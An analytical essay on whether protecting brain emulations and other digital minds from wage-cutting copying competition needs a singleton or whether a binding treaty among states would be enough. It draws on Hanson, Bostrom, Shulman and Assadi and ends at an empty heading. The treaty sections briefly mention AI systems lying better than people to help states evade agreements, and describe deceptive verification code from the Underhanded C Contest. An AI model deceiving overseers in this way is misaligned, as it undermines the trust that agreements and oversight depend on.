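# Whether protecting digital minds from Malthusian competition requires global coordination or a singleton

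## Emulations, copying and subsistence wages

A brain emulation is software that models a particular human brain. To make one, technicians would scan the brain, work out how each small part responds to its inputs, and build software that behaves as the scanned person would have. Older texts call this an "upload", and some later ones an "em". Nobody has yet made one from a human being. Economists and philosophers have argued about emulations since the 1990s, largely because anyone with the file and a spare computer could copy a trained adult worker in moments. If people copy emulations freely, wages might fall until a working emulation earns only enough to pay for its hardware and electricity. Some writers think no country could prevent this without the cooperation of all the other countries.

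*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outputs, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make up a memory, whereas an emulation of the diarist would either recall the event or report that it could not. "Digital mind" is a broader term for any mind that runs on a computer, whether an emulation or an AI system with interests of its own.

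Brain emulation research has got about as far as worms, flies and small fish. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution, and work on mice and humans is still at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest brain map to date, described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), is of a male fruit fly. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) gives three to eight years for full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish and "a few decades" for a human. This estimate is hardly independent, since one of the institute's scientists also co-wrote the 2025 report. Earlier in 2026, the company Eon Systems claimed to have "uploaded" a fly. In response, researchers in Seattle trained a worm's neural wiring to make a virtual fly's body walk, and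 Eon's head of engineering conceded to The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that his company's model was not a full copy.

### The contract lawyer and her copies

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson works out what copying would do to wages. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether the world contains more minds like hers. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start without them. Hanson supposes that she might well agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, and that she might think so if its wages and any starting money would cover some minimum standard of living.

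A copy can even start out in debt. If contract lawyers earn much more than a copy needs, a lender can pay for the copy's hardware and collect repayments from its wages, and the copy may still prefer this life to none. So copying does not require a rich or generous sponsor. Hanson then adds the lawyer's own feelings about having copies, who would be company for her but would also compete with her for clients. She makes copies as long as the expected income stays above a threshold that reflects these feelings.

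That threshold may be high or low, but it cannot stay below the subsistence level for long. An emulation's subsistence level is the cost of the hardware, energy and upkeep it needs to run.

An invented example shows how the wage falls. Suppose that a trade consists of 1,000 emulated contract lawyers who each earn 100 a month. Running one costs 10 a month, including hardware repayments. Clients spend a total of 100,000 a month on contracts, even as the price of a contract drops. Every lawyer is willing to make copies as long as the wage exceeds the running cost, and their number doubles each month.

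| Months elapsed | Lawyers | Monthly wage | Left after running cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 25 | 15 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

After three months, a copy still earns 2.5 more than it costs, so copying continues. It stops during the fourth month, when there are 10,000 lawyers earning 10 each, just enough to cover their costs. Clients pay the same total as before and get ten times as much work.

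Faster growth in demand would not stop the wage from falling to 10. If clients doubled their spending every year, the wage would reach 10 about nine days later than in the table, and from then on the extra spending would support more lawyers at the same wage. Very few emulations need to be willing to copy themselves. If the market started with 999 human lawyers and a single emulation whose copies doubled every month, the wage would reach 10 about ten months later than in the table. By then the human lawyers would have left the trade, because humans cannot live on that wage.

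Hanson concludes that the wage of a whole trade falls to near the lowest wage that any one emulation willing to copy itself will accept. Suppose one emulated lawyer refuses to make copies at a wage below 30, while another will accept 12. The first lawyer stops making copies once the trade has about 3,300 members and the wage has fallen to 30. The second continues until the trade has about 8,300 members and the wage is 12, and the first lawyer and its copies must then accept that wage or leave the trade. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers has risen, and a large share of those still working are copies of one person.

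These examples assume that each copy decides for itself whether to copy again. A family that decided jointly would stop copying earlier. With 999 human competitors who stayed in the trade, the single emulation's family would profit most at about 2,200 members and a wage near 32, because any further member would cost the family more than it brought in. Hanson expects some families to centralise their decisions in this way. His argument therefore requires "a few" willing emulations, and he explains in a footnote that he means enough that they cannot effectively conspire to keep wages high.

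He also lists some things that would slow the process. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so programmers would lose their jobs before janitors did. People learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, which takes time even for a fast mind. And a thousand copies of one lawyer may all think alike, which hardly matters in contract law but could be a handicap in work where originality is valued.

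### Would wages fall all the way?

The argument so far implies that wages fall to the lowest level some willing emulation accepts, which could still pay for a comfortable life. Hanson admits that few people today who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence wages. If their values stayed fixed, copying would stop at what he calls a values limit, where almost no capable emulation thinks more copies are worth making.

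He doubts that values would stay fixed. Emulations who accept lower wages make more copies, and the copies inherit their values far more reliably than children inherit their parents'. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable people with unusually low demands, since those people are the most likely to repay. After enough rounds of copying, the descendants of a few such people would make up most of the population, and wages would approach a subsistence limit. At that limit, cutting living standards further would reduce an emulation's output so much that it could not afford even the lower standard.

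Hanson expects spending that pays for itself in higher productivity to continue and only "frills" to disappear, so emulations would not become as poor as possible. He also thinks total wealth would rise throughout, so ordinary humans who owned shares in the firms that lend to emulations could get richer while their wages collapsed.

This second step, from a tolerable wage to subsistence, is less secure than the fall shown in the table, which depends only on ordinary supply and demand. It requires a theory of how values evolve under copying. Hanson supports that theory with general Darwinian reasoning, and it can't yet be tested because no population of emulations exists.

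Hanson also assumes that emulations arrive before anyone can program human-level AI, because otherwise human minds would no longer be the scarce input. That order now looks unlikely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo, puts human emulation decades away and human-level AI sooner. It also estimates that running one emulation on today's hardware would cost roughly $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, though its author used the AI system Claude extensively for such estimates. At anything close to that price, a copied lawyer could not earn enough to cover her running costs, so the wage argument starts to apply only once computing is far cheaper.

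The argument can also apply to AI systems that were not made from brain scans. Such a system could end up in the lawyer's position if it has interests of its own and someone can copy it for the price of its hardware.

### An income guarantee with unlimited copying

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) why a state guaranteeing every emulation an income above subsistence would fail if people could still make as many copies as they liked.

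His explanation starts from Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued around 1800 that higher wages lead workers to raise more children, whose labour then drives wages back down. In a Malthusian outcome, the population has grown until the typical member earns only enough to exist. Over the last two centuries, average income has instead risen, because the world economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom attributes this to two limits on population growth. Most people do not want as many children as they could support, and human reproduction is slow, because a couple can have only about one child a year and the child takes a decade and a half to reach sexual maturity. The second limit does not apply to emulations, because a copy is an adult from its first moment. The first would also weaken if Hanson is right about selection. Bostrom thinks that a population of emulations could double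 in days or less, and he makes the same point about AI systems.

Now suppose the state tops up every emulation's income to 20 a month. Without this support, copying stopped at 10,000 lawyers because the next copy could not cover its running cost. The guarantee removes that limit, which was the only one on the population, because every additional copy receives 20 whether or not any client wants its services.

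The bill then grows with the population. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent of national output and the number of emulations doubles every month. If output stays constant, the bill exceeds it in the seventh month. If output doubles every year, which would be extraordinary growth by present standards, the bill exceeds it in the eighth month. Even if output doubles every two months, the bill exceeds it after a little over thirteen months.

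Bostrom claims that the programme would fail "even given stellar economic growth rates". Strictly, it fails at any growth rate slower than the rate of copying, and an economy that doubled as often as its population could keep paying for a while. Bostrom argues that physics rules this out in the long run. Even a civilisation that expanded in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, at a rate that rises with the square of time. Unconstrained copying can easily be exponential, and exponential growth eventually overtakes any polynomial growth.

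So a state cannot guarantee a decent income to every emulation that might ever exist unless it limits their number. The calculation does not rule out a guarantee for a limited population.

### Low pay and low welfare

An emulation on a subsistence wage can pay for its hardware, energy and upkeep, and it need not feel hungry or cold. People tend to associate subsistence wages with hunger because humans need the money for food, shelter and medicine. Hanson suggests that billions of small emulations could live and work in one high-rise with room for everybody, and that those who preferred virtual surroundings could relax in any they liked, provided the simulations were not too expensive. He thinks most such lives would be worth living.

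A high legal wage would not guarantee emulations a good life, because it would not protect them from torture or enslavement. Hanson points out that someone could torture an emulation without leaving physical evidence, and that a pirate who stole a single copy could run millions more as slaves.

Still, the two are connected by how a worker spends her time. Take a lawyer who earns exactly 10 for a month's work and costs 10 to run. If she spends half the month on music and friends while her hardware stays on, she earns 5 and cannot pay her bill. She can afford rest only if it improves her work enough to make up the lost earnings. If she rests merely for enjoyment, then under full competition she loses her place to a copy who does not. Bostrom describes where this might lead in a scenario he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", in which the fittest workers do repetitive, high-intensity drudgery without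 a break. They may be conscious and their economy may be very productive, but humour, play, love and art have become rare or have vanished because they no longer help anyone to compete.

A welfare floor is a legally guaranteed minimum of pay, rest, running time or treatment for emulations. It makes sense only if emulations have welfare to protect. Hanson expects some people to doubt that emulations feel anything, and many others to believe they do because they would act exactly as if they did. Bostrom holds that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon, and anyone who argues for a floor has to accept something like this.

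### One state or many

Contract drafting can be sent electronically, and so, as Hanson notes, can an emulation. If one state enforces a welfare floor and another does not, a client in the first who finds the local lawyers too expensive can send the work to the second, and an employer can move the whole firm there. Hanson saw the same problem with outright bans in 1994. He wrote that without a world government or strong agreements among states, some country would eventually develop emulations, and a ban elsewhere would only delay them.

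Bostrom draws a stronger conclusion about this kind of competition in general, arguing that under certain conditions only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could keep it from destroying what people value. But a state that loses some business to its neighbours may still be able to protect the emulations within its borders. This leaves the questions of whether one jurisdiction can maintain a welfare floor alone and, if not, whether an alliance with its main trading partners would be enough or every state would have to take part.

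## The case that only a singleton can hold a welfare floor

Bostrom thinks that one jurisdiction could not protect its emulations from competition for long, and that an alliance could do so only if no outsider could compete with it. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he sees no strong reason to expect that competition among digital minds will destroy what people value, or to rule it out, and asks what anyone could do about it if it were the default.

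The argument concerns two kinds of mind. Hobbyists, whom Bostrom usually calls "eudaemonic" agents, are conscious and do some things for their own sake. Maximisers do only what helps them gain resources and multiply, and they need not be conscious. In another of his scenarios, emulations hire specialised software modules to do their accounts, then to put their thoughts into words, and finally to make decisions about their personal lives. Emulations that keep these abilities are less efficient, so they lose work to those that have given them up. Eventually a great deal of intelligent work might go on with nobody conscious to benefit from it.

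Bostrom does not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows.

1. Left to itself, competition favours maximisers over hobbyists.
2. Nobody can keep every maximiser from coming into existence.
3. Hobbyists therefore survive only if some authority changes what competition rewards, through taxes, subsidies or bans.
4. A local power that does this gives up some output.
5. Powers that give up output lose ground to powers that do not, until they disappear, dwindle or drop the policy.
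6. A power with no outside competitors cannot lose ground in this way.

He concludes that only a singleton can keep such a policy in the long run. He does not discuss a minimum wage or guaranteed rest for emulations, but a welfare floor is a policy of this kind, because it makes employers pay for things that competition would otherwise remove.

### Keeping maximisers out

Technicians could catch copying errors by checking each emulation against the original before running it, and error-correcting codes would make accidental changes negligibly rare. But emulations would also learn, acquire new abilities and exchange modules, and nobody could foresee all the results. Bostrom thinks a society determined to stop every maximiser from arising in these ways might have to forbid experiment and reorganisation altogether.

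Another problem is that some people already have the relevant values. Bostrom assumes that some living humans would upload, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) offers some evidence from a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Someone who expects to survive as her own copy has less reason to object when an employer deletes her and runs the copy. As with the fall in wages, a few such people are enough. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in his *Book Review* of Hanson's *The Age of Em* that employers can ignore the 99 per cent of people who are horrified and copy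 the other 1 per cent.

A state could refuse to license copies of such people, but another state could license them, so screening has the same problem as a welfare floor.

### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom prefers taxes to bans. A ban would lose all the useful work that maximisers do, whereas a tax on outsourcing would limit that work to the tasks where it brings the largest returns. The government could then set the rate high enough for hobbyists to thrive. He does not want to eliminate maximisers, who are a danger only when they reduce the resources available to hobbyists. Property-owning robots that felt nothing might even leave hobbyists with a smaller share of a much larger total.

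If people value hobbyist lives, they could presumably pay for them with their own money, without a subsidy. Bostrom has some doubts about this. Maximisers might rob hobbyists, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Values might drift over long periods. And a million people might all want hobbyists to exist in the far future, while each sees that one contribution would make no difference and spends the money on something else.

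A state can deal with robbery through its police and with free-riding through its taxes, and it can at least try to counteract drift. So these problems alone don't require a singleton, and the case for one depends on what happens between states.

### Competition between powers

Bostrom argues briefly that a local power could control what happens inside its borders, but unless its policy also happened to maximise total productivity, selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level". Powers that pursued output alone would outperform the others. He adds that this could happen quickly, since emulations reproduce fast.

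How much a welfare floor reduces output depends on what it requires. In an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson compared an emulation that works for eight hours and then ends with one that works for eight hours and then rests for sixteen. The first needs only a third as much hardware per hour of work, so a floor that guaranteed sixteen hours of rest would triple an employer's hardware costs.

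Hanson also suggested that employers could retire the short-lived copy to a slow life of leisure instead of ending it, since running an emulation at half speed costs half as much. Suppose every copy retires after eight hours' work and then runs at a thousandth of normal speed for ever. If the workforce doubles every month, the accumulated retirees add about 13 per cent to the hardware bill. Both rules keep every worker in existence, but slow retirement is a far smaller handicap, at least while growth continues.

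Shulman gives reasons to expect a larger handicap. An employer could save an emulation's state at regular intervals, find the state in which it worked best, run a copy of that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. It requires workers who do not mind being deleted. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

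That would be a one-off gain. A state without it would be poorer than its rival, but its share of the world economy need not keep falling if both grew at the same rate. Shulman expects a bigger advantage from experiments on copies. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies of one member by different methods, keep those that learned best, delete the rest and start again from the survivors. These gains accumulate, so a state that forbade the experiments would fall further behind with every round.

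Shulman calls his paper "a very brief sketch" and does not calculate either gain. A state that protects digital minds could also keep some of the benefit by allowing deletion with consent. It would then have to decide how much that consent should count when employers have selected and trained workers to give it.

Even Hanson, who does not regard the emulation economy as a dystopia that somebody must prevent, grants that a floor is a handicap. In io9's paraphrase, he agrees that minimum wage laws could raise emulations' pay, but says they could put the jurisdictions that adopt them at a competitive disadvantage. The further the legal wage rose above the natural one, the more eagerly businesspeople would evade it by running hidden copies of themselves, and enforcement might have to be draconian.

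Hanson goes further in his directly quoted remarks. He says that if most jurisdictions are slow and cautious about the first emulations, the new economy will grow in the few that are not, and "Such places would soon dominate the world." But a jurisdiction that hesitates to admit emulations forgoes nearly the whole emulation economy, while one that admits them and guarantees them some rest loses only the work that cheaper emulations elsewhere can take. Hanson's remarks are therefore better evidence for the direction of the competitive effect in Bostrom's step than for its size.

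Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes the same mechanism in many other settings. In one, rats colonise an island and multiply until food runs short. Rats who give up making art to spend more time foraging then displace those who don't, and any sect that tries to revive art dies out within a few generations. Alexander also considers a community that walls itself off from such competition. It can let others overtake it, join the race, or put ever more resources into the wall. The last option extends Bostrom's argument, because a protecting state might lose output by maintaining its welfare floor and also have to divert resources to defence.

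*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and that the outcome changes if they are only 95 per cent selfish. That unselfishness could help a protecting state if enough of its clients would pay extra for work done by well-treated emulations. It is less reassuring about the emulations themselves, because competition under free copying would tend to remove their remaining 5 per cent of unselfishness.

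### Extinct or outgrown

Bostrom points out that "outcompeted" can mean two things. Hobbyists might lose their resources to maximisers until they died out. Or they might live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept shrinking.

The difference matters a great deal for a welfare floor. Suppose a protecting state and a lax state start with economies of equal size, but the protecting state's economy doubles every two years and the lax state's doubles every year.

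| Years elapsed | Protecting state's economy (start = 1) | Lax state's economy (start = 1) | Protecting state's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 3% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |

After twenty years the protecting state is a thousand times as rich as it was, but its share of the world economy is almost zero. If it has kept its population from growing faster than its economy, every emulation in it can still receive the full welfare floor.

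Bostrom would call this outcome a disaster too, because the maximisers would have used up space, sunlight and matter that hobbyists could have put to better use. He allows in a footnote that strict property rights might limit the loss to resources the hobbyists never owned. This is a good reason to want a floor that covers most of the digital minds that will ever exist, but not a reason to think that a protecting state must abandon its own floor.

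For that to happen, the larger power has to overrun the smaller one or force it to change its laws. Bostrom finds it questionable whether hobbyists could hold off maximisers in the long run, but he doesn't say how the takeover would happen. Shulman describes one way, in which two powers have weapons of mass destruction and whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely but lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, so they hold back. A superorganism, whose members accept deletion every day, would find the loss acceptable. It would need a little over three doublings to regain its former size. Shulman thinks economies of emulations might double in weeks, in which case the recovery would take two or three months.

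The example shows that deterrence that works on humans may fail against a society of superorganisms, but not that every large lax state would be such a society or that attacking would always be so easy.

### Dropping protections early

Bostrom suggests that powers expecting to lose to their rivals may cut back their protections in advance, so changes that would otherwise take a long time could appear immediately. Shulman likewise thinks nations might abandon their regulations to stop a less regulated rival from gaining economic and military dominance.

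This anticipation effect depends on what a government wants. Repealing the floor makes sense for a government that wants to keep its place in the world and believes repeal will do so. A government that cared mainly about its emulations would gain nothing by repealing the floor now to avoid losing it later, unless it expected a conqueror to treat them even worse. A government that expected to shrink only relative to others might not mind the decline.

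On the other hand, the effect works through expectations, so it can occur even if the danger is not real. Ministers who believed that lax neighbours were about to gain a large lead might repeal a floor they could have safely kept. Their neighbours might then repeal theirs in response.

### The detour through war

Bostrom considers one way hobbyists could survive without anyone setting up a singleton beforehand. If property rights broke down and a general war for resources began, he is less sure than an ecologist might be that the less efficient kind of mind would die out, as happens when two species compete for one niche. These agents can form alliances, and he expects the alliances to mix hobbyists with maximisers.

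Human allies can change sides, but more advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance and prove that they had, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motives. While the war was undecided, each coalition would bargain for the allegiance of unaffiliated agents, and some hobbyists would get favourable terms from the coalition that went on to win. Those terms might last for ever, because the winning coalition's members could never change sides.

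Bostrom calls this a costly and risky detour. The victorious alliance would be a kind of singleton, a global regime able to enforce basic laws on its members, and people could have created one without the war. Still, if he is right about the bargaining, less productive minds can gain protection by offering something other than output. The story also works only if one coalition wins. If two coalitions with permanent members fought to a standstill, the hobbyists in each would be safe from their own allies, but the coalitions would still compete.

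Even a victorious alliance would have to prevent challenges from within. Bostrom proposes separate tax codes for hobbyists and maximisers, and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous types. Shulman explains how emulations could enforce such laws. A government could staff its police and bureaucracy with copies of one trusted emulation and replace each copy after a short period of work, before its loyalties could drift. There might be one such officer for every other resident. He notes that such a force could uphold either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian one.

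### How much counts as a singleton

It is not obvious what sort of arrangement the conclusion calls for. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

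The term "singleton" is broad enough to cover a world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules almost unnoticed. Bostrom's 2004 paper also lists a stable alliance of leading powers. Even a moral code could qualify. If its followers favour one another, and enough agents follow it and can detect those who don't, the rest have a selfish reason to join. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code then coordinates behaviour across the whole world.

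According to him, all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. Keeping a welfare floor despite competition between states seems to be such a problem, so the thesis that only a singleton can keep a floor looks nearly true by definition.

The objection is right about part of the thesis. If someone suggests that a treaty would be enough, a defender of Bostrom can reply that a treaty strong enough to work would itself be a singleton. This reply saves the thesis but leaves open whether the world needs a government or a treaty.

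However, the thesis also implies that no state can keep a floor on its own while its rivals go without one. Whether that is true depends on how much a floor reduces output and what happens to states that fall behind, not on any definition. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, the researcher treats world government, strong global coordination and defensive advantage as separate ways humanity might come to choose its own future. Defensive advantage means that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. If that condition held, small powers might survive without any coordination, and Bostrom's thesis would be false even on his broad definition.

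Some successful agreements would also fall short of a singleton. If every state kept a treaty on emulations' minimum running time but went on arming itself, setting its own taxes and quarrelling over borders, the treaty would have solved one global problem. Yet nobody would have the two powers in Bostrom's definition, and humanity would hardly "behave roughly like a coherent agent", as a singleton must under the definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site. It is better to reserve the word "singleton" for arrangements with both powers, so that the question stays open.

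Shulman's own proposals make a narrow treaty easier to imagine. Two distrustful states, each run by copies from its own superorganism, could set up joint inspection teams with members from both. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, but could otherwise send only public messages too short to hide codes. Regularly restoring the inspectors to an earlier saved state would stop them from carrying home military secrets. Shulman thinks states could extend this system until it produced a global singleton. They could also use it for a single treaty only.

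### Premises still to be tested

If "singleton" is used in the stricter sense, Bostrom's argument has a gap. A power without competitors would escape the pressure to drop its welfare floor, but powers with competitors would not necessarily give in to that pressure. A floor can last as long as no state gains enough by dropping it to endanger the states that keep it. A singleton would ensure this, but so might a treaty, trade penalties that cancelled the gain, or defences that made the gain useless for conquest.

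Whether any of these would be enough depends partly on how fast lax economies would pull ahead. Protecting states would have plenty of time to respond if the floor reduced their output only slightly and only once, but they might have almost none if it reduced output a lot and the lax states' advantage accumulated every few weeks. The answer also depends on whether a state that has become relatively small can still defend itself, and on whether others can put pressure on a lax state before it outgrows them.

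The conclusion also depends on a singleton forming and then enforcing a good standard. Bostrom thinks one will probably form eventually, mainly because political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and regional alliances. He notes, though, that wider use of cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to establish. He is more guarded about the result, because a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He also treats which policies to promote now as a separate question from whether only a singleton could work.

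## The case that a binding agreement among states would be enough

A treaty setting minimum protections for digital minds would remove most of the advantage that lax states have over protective ones. If every state with a large emulation economy signed it and complied, none would lose work to a neighbour with lower standards. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* treats strong coordination between states as one of three conditions that could stop competition from determining what the world becomes.

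Assadi calls the alternative an "evolutionary future", in which competition has pushed the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this happened when farming spread. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farmed land supported more people, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Nobody could have prevented this, because Stone Age peoples had no means of coordinating across the world. He thinks it could happen again if competition reshaped the goals of digital minds.

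A world government could forbid practices that bring a competitive advantage but that few people want, and states that coordinated closely enough could do the same without one. A state with a strong defensive advantage could ignore its rivals. Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these three conditions. None of them guarantees success, since a world government, for example, might never use its power for this purpose.

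The chance of an evolutionary future is therefore at least the chance that all three conditions are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not put numbers into the formula. To illustrate, suppose someone sets the three factors at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The product is 0.21, so to be consistent this person must put the chance of an evolutionary future at 21 per cent or more. Bostrom's thesis, with "singleton" in the strict sense, amounts to setting the second and third factors at 1, which raises the bound to 60 per cent. If a treaty could work but defensive advantage could not, the bound would be 42 per cent.

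The second factor is conditional, which matters for treaties because whatever prevents a world government, such as mutual distrust, may also prevent strong coordination. Raising that factor from 0.7 to 0.9 for this reason would give a bound of 27 per cent. With three equal factors, bringing the bound below 1 per cent would require being nearly 80 per cent sure that each condition would hold even if the others failed. Assadi aims to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the danger.

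A treaty that set a welfare floor would have to stop only one kind of competition, which should be easier than deciding the whole future. On the other hand, even if humanity chose its future deliberately, it might leave emulations unprotected.

### Why rational states fail to agree

Assadi's main example of a failed bargain is war. War destroys things that both sides could have kept if they had settled beforehand on terms that reflected who was likely to win. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, he explains why even rational states may fail to reach such a settlement.

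States often have private information that they cannot safely reveal to their rivals. For example, the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without helping an enemy to destroy them. A welfare treaty would face the same problem, because a state could hardly open its computers to show that none held overworked copies of digital minds without also revealing what its laboratories and armed forces were computing.

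States might be unable to commit to an agreement even if they knew everything about each other. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and the second hands over 60 per cent of the disputed resources to avoid one. The first country is then stronger and can demand more. Similarly, a state with lax rules on emulations might promise to adopt the floor once it had caught up with its richer neighbours, but by then it might be too strong for anyone to make it do so.

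Assadi mentions techniques that might help with both problems. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and states might one day use such proofs to show each other only what a bargain requires. For commitment, he cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that parties to environmental treaties deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they break the agreement.

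The deposit would have to grow with a state's economy to keep deterring violations. Losing a deposit equal to a year's output would badly hurt any state today. But if a state's output doubled every month, after four months it would produce more than that amount in a single month.

### Treaty bots

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that states could have an agreement enforced by "treaty bots", AI systems built for that purpose. A treaty bot could apply terms that call for judgement, which are hard to write into a legal contract. A welfare floor would probably contain such terms, because somebody would have to decide whether a copy had freely agreed to its working hours. Bostrom and Shulman think that for many purposes the bot would need at least human-level intelligence.

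Two states that distrust each other would both have to trust the bot. If one is better at software, they could still build the bot together from a design both understood, but only if the weaker state could detect any hidden flaw the stronger one slipped in. If it could not, the weaker state could design the bot alone and let the stronger one inspect it. The weaker state would then know that its rival had hidden nothing in the bot, and the stronger state would be skilled enough to find anything the weaker one had hidden. This fails if the weaker state cannot build a bot that is good enough for the job.

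A state that can neither find its rival's tricks nor build a capable bot has no method to use. That could easily happen, since a state whose emulation economy had pulled ahead would probably also have better software. The methods are most likely to work early, while the parties are still fairly evenly matched.

Finding hidden flaws is hard even in ordinary programs. Assadi describes the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants had to write a program that looked harmless to expert readers but cheated. In the scenario, two states had agreed to disarm, and the program compared measurements of an object with those of a known nuclear weapon and returned only yes or no. The winning entry changed how much of the data the program compared, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a weapon. A state could have used it to take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

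Assadi notes that the trick might have failed in a programming language that allows formal proofs of what a program does, though the parties could still misinterpret a program they had written together. A treaty bot might be much harder to check than the contest entries. If it were like today's machine-learning systems but vastly larger, its code might be almost as hard to understand as a human brain.

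Bostrom and Shulman also think AI looks more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them. Even with an AI that enforced a treaty perfectly, states would still have to agree on how high the floor should be and who should pay for it. Some AI systems might also lie better than people do, which would help states evade existing agreements.

### Agreements that enforced themselves

People have sometimes kept to demanding agreements without a higher authority to enforce them. Assadi cites an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of fishing licences and divided their waters into numbered spots, spaced so that boats did not interfere with one another. They drew lots for starting positions, and each boat then moved along one spot a day, so that everyone had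 a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored the system themselves.

Cheating in Alanya would have been easy to notice, because a fisher who found another boat at his spot knew at once that someone had broken the rules. But a state that protects its emulations and loses contracts to a neighbour cannot tell from the loss alone whether the neighbour is denying its emulations rest or just has better software.

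The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better test, since its parties are states. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat, which administers it, counts 198 parties. According to the secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025), 169 of them had ratified the Kigali Amendment by November 2025. The amendment extends the treaty to gases that warm the climate but do not deplete ozone.

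A treaty can have many members and still achieve little. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a treaty must get states to join, make them comply, and do both while requiring them to change their behaviour substantially. Any treaty can achieve the first two by requiring very little. For example, every state might sign and obey a welfare treaty that guaranteed emulations one minute of rest a year, but it would barely help them. Barrett warns that tougher penalties can also weaken a treaty, because states that expect to face them may insist on weaker obligations.

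In his view, the Montreal Protocol does all three things, partly because of its rules on trade. *Article 4*, as published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, requires members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members and exports to them. It exempts a non-member that submits its data and convinces a meeting of the parties that it fully complies, so the bans penalize states for what they do and not merely for refusing to sign. The treaty also limits each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A company that moved its factory to a non-member would therefore lose most of its customers.

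In 1990 the members added payments, through which rich countries cover the extra costs that poorer ones incur by complying. By July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), a pamphlet also by Barrett, explains that the treaty needed the payments so that developing countries would lose nothing by joining, and the trade ban to penalize those that stayed out.

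Both influenced India's decision to join the protocol. India at first resisted it and planned to produce more CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. It signed in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and members were offering to help pay for a phase-out.

A threat works only if others expect the states making it to carry it out. Barrett argues that members had their own reasons to enforce the ban, since it kept CFC production from moving abroad. Outsiders believed the threat, and as of 2008 members had never had to impose the ban. He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a generous limit for that period as a condition of taking part, so it could in effect decide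 how severe its punishment would be.

In an earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found in two different models that such treaties, which no third party can enforce, can achieve little. Some economists later argued that the Montreal Protocol only recorded what its members would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation and reached the opposite conclusion. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so this dispute depends on how well economists can model it. India's change of course at least suggests that the treaty did more than record existing plans.

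### What a welfare treaty would lack

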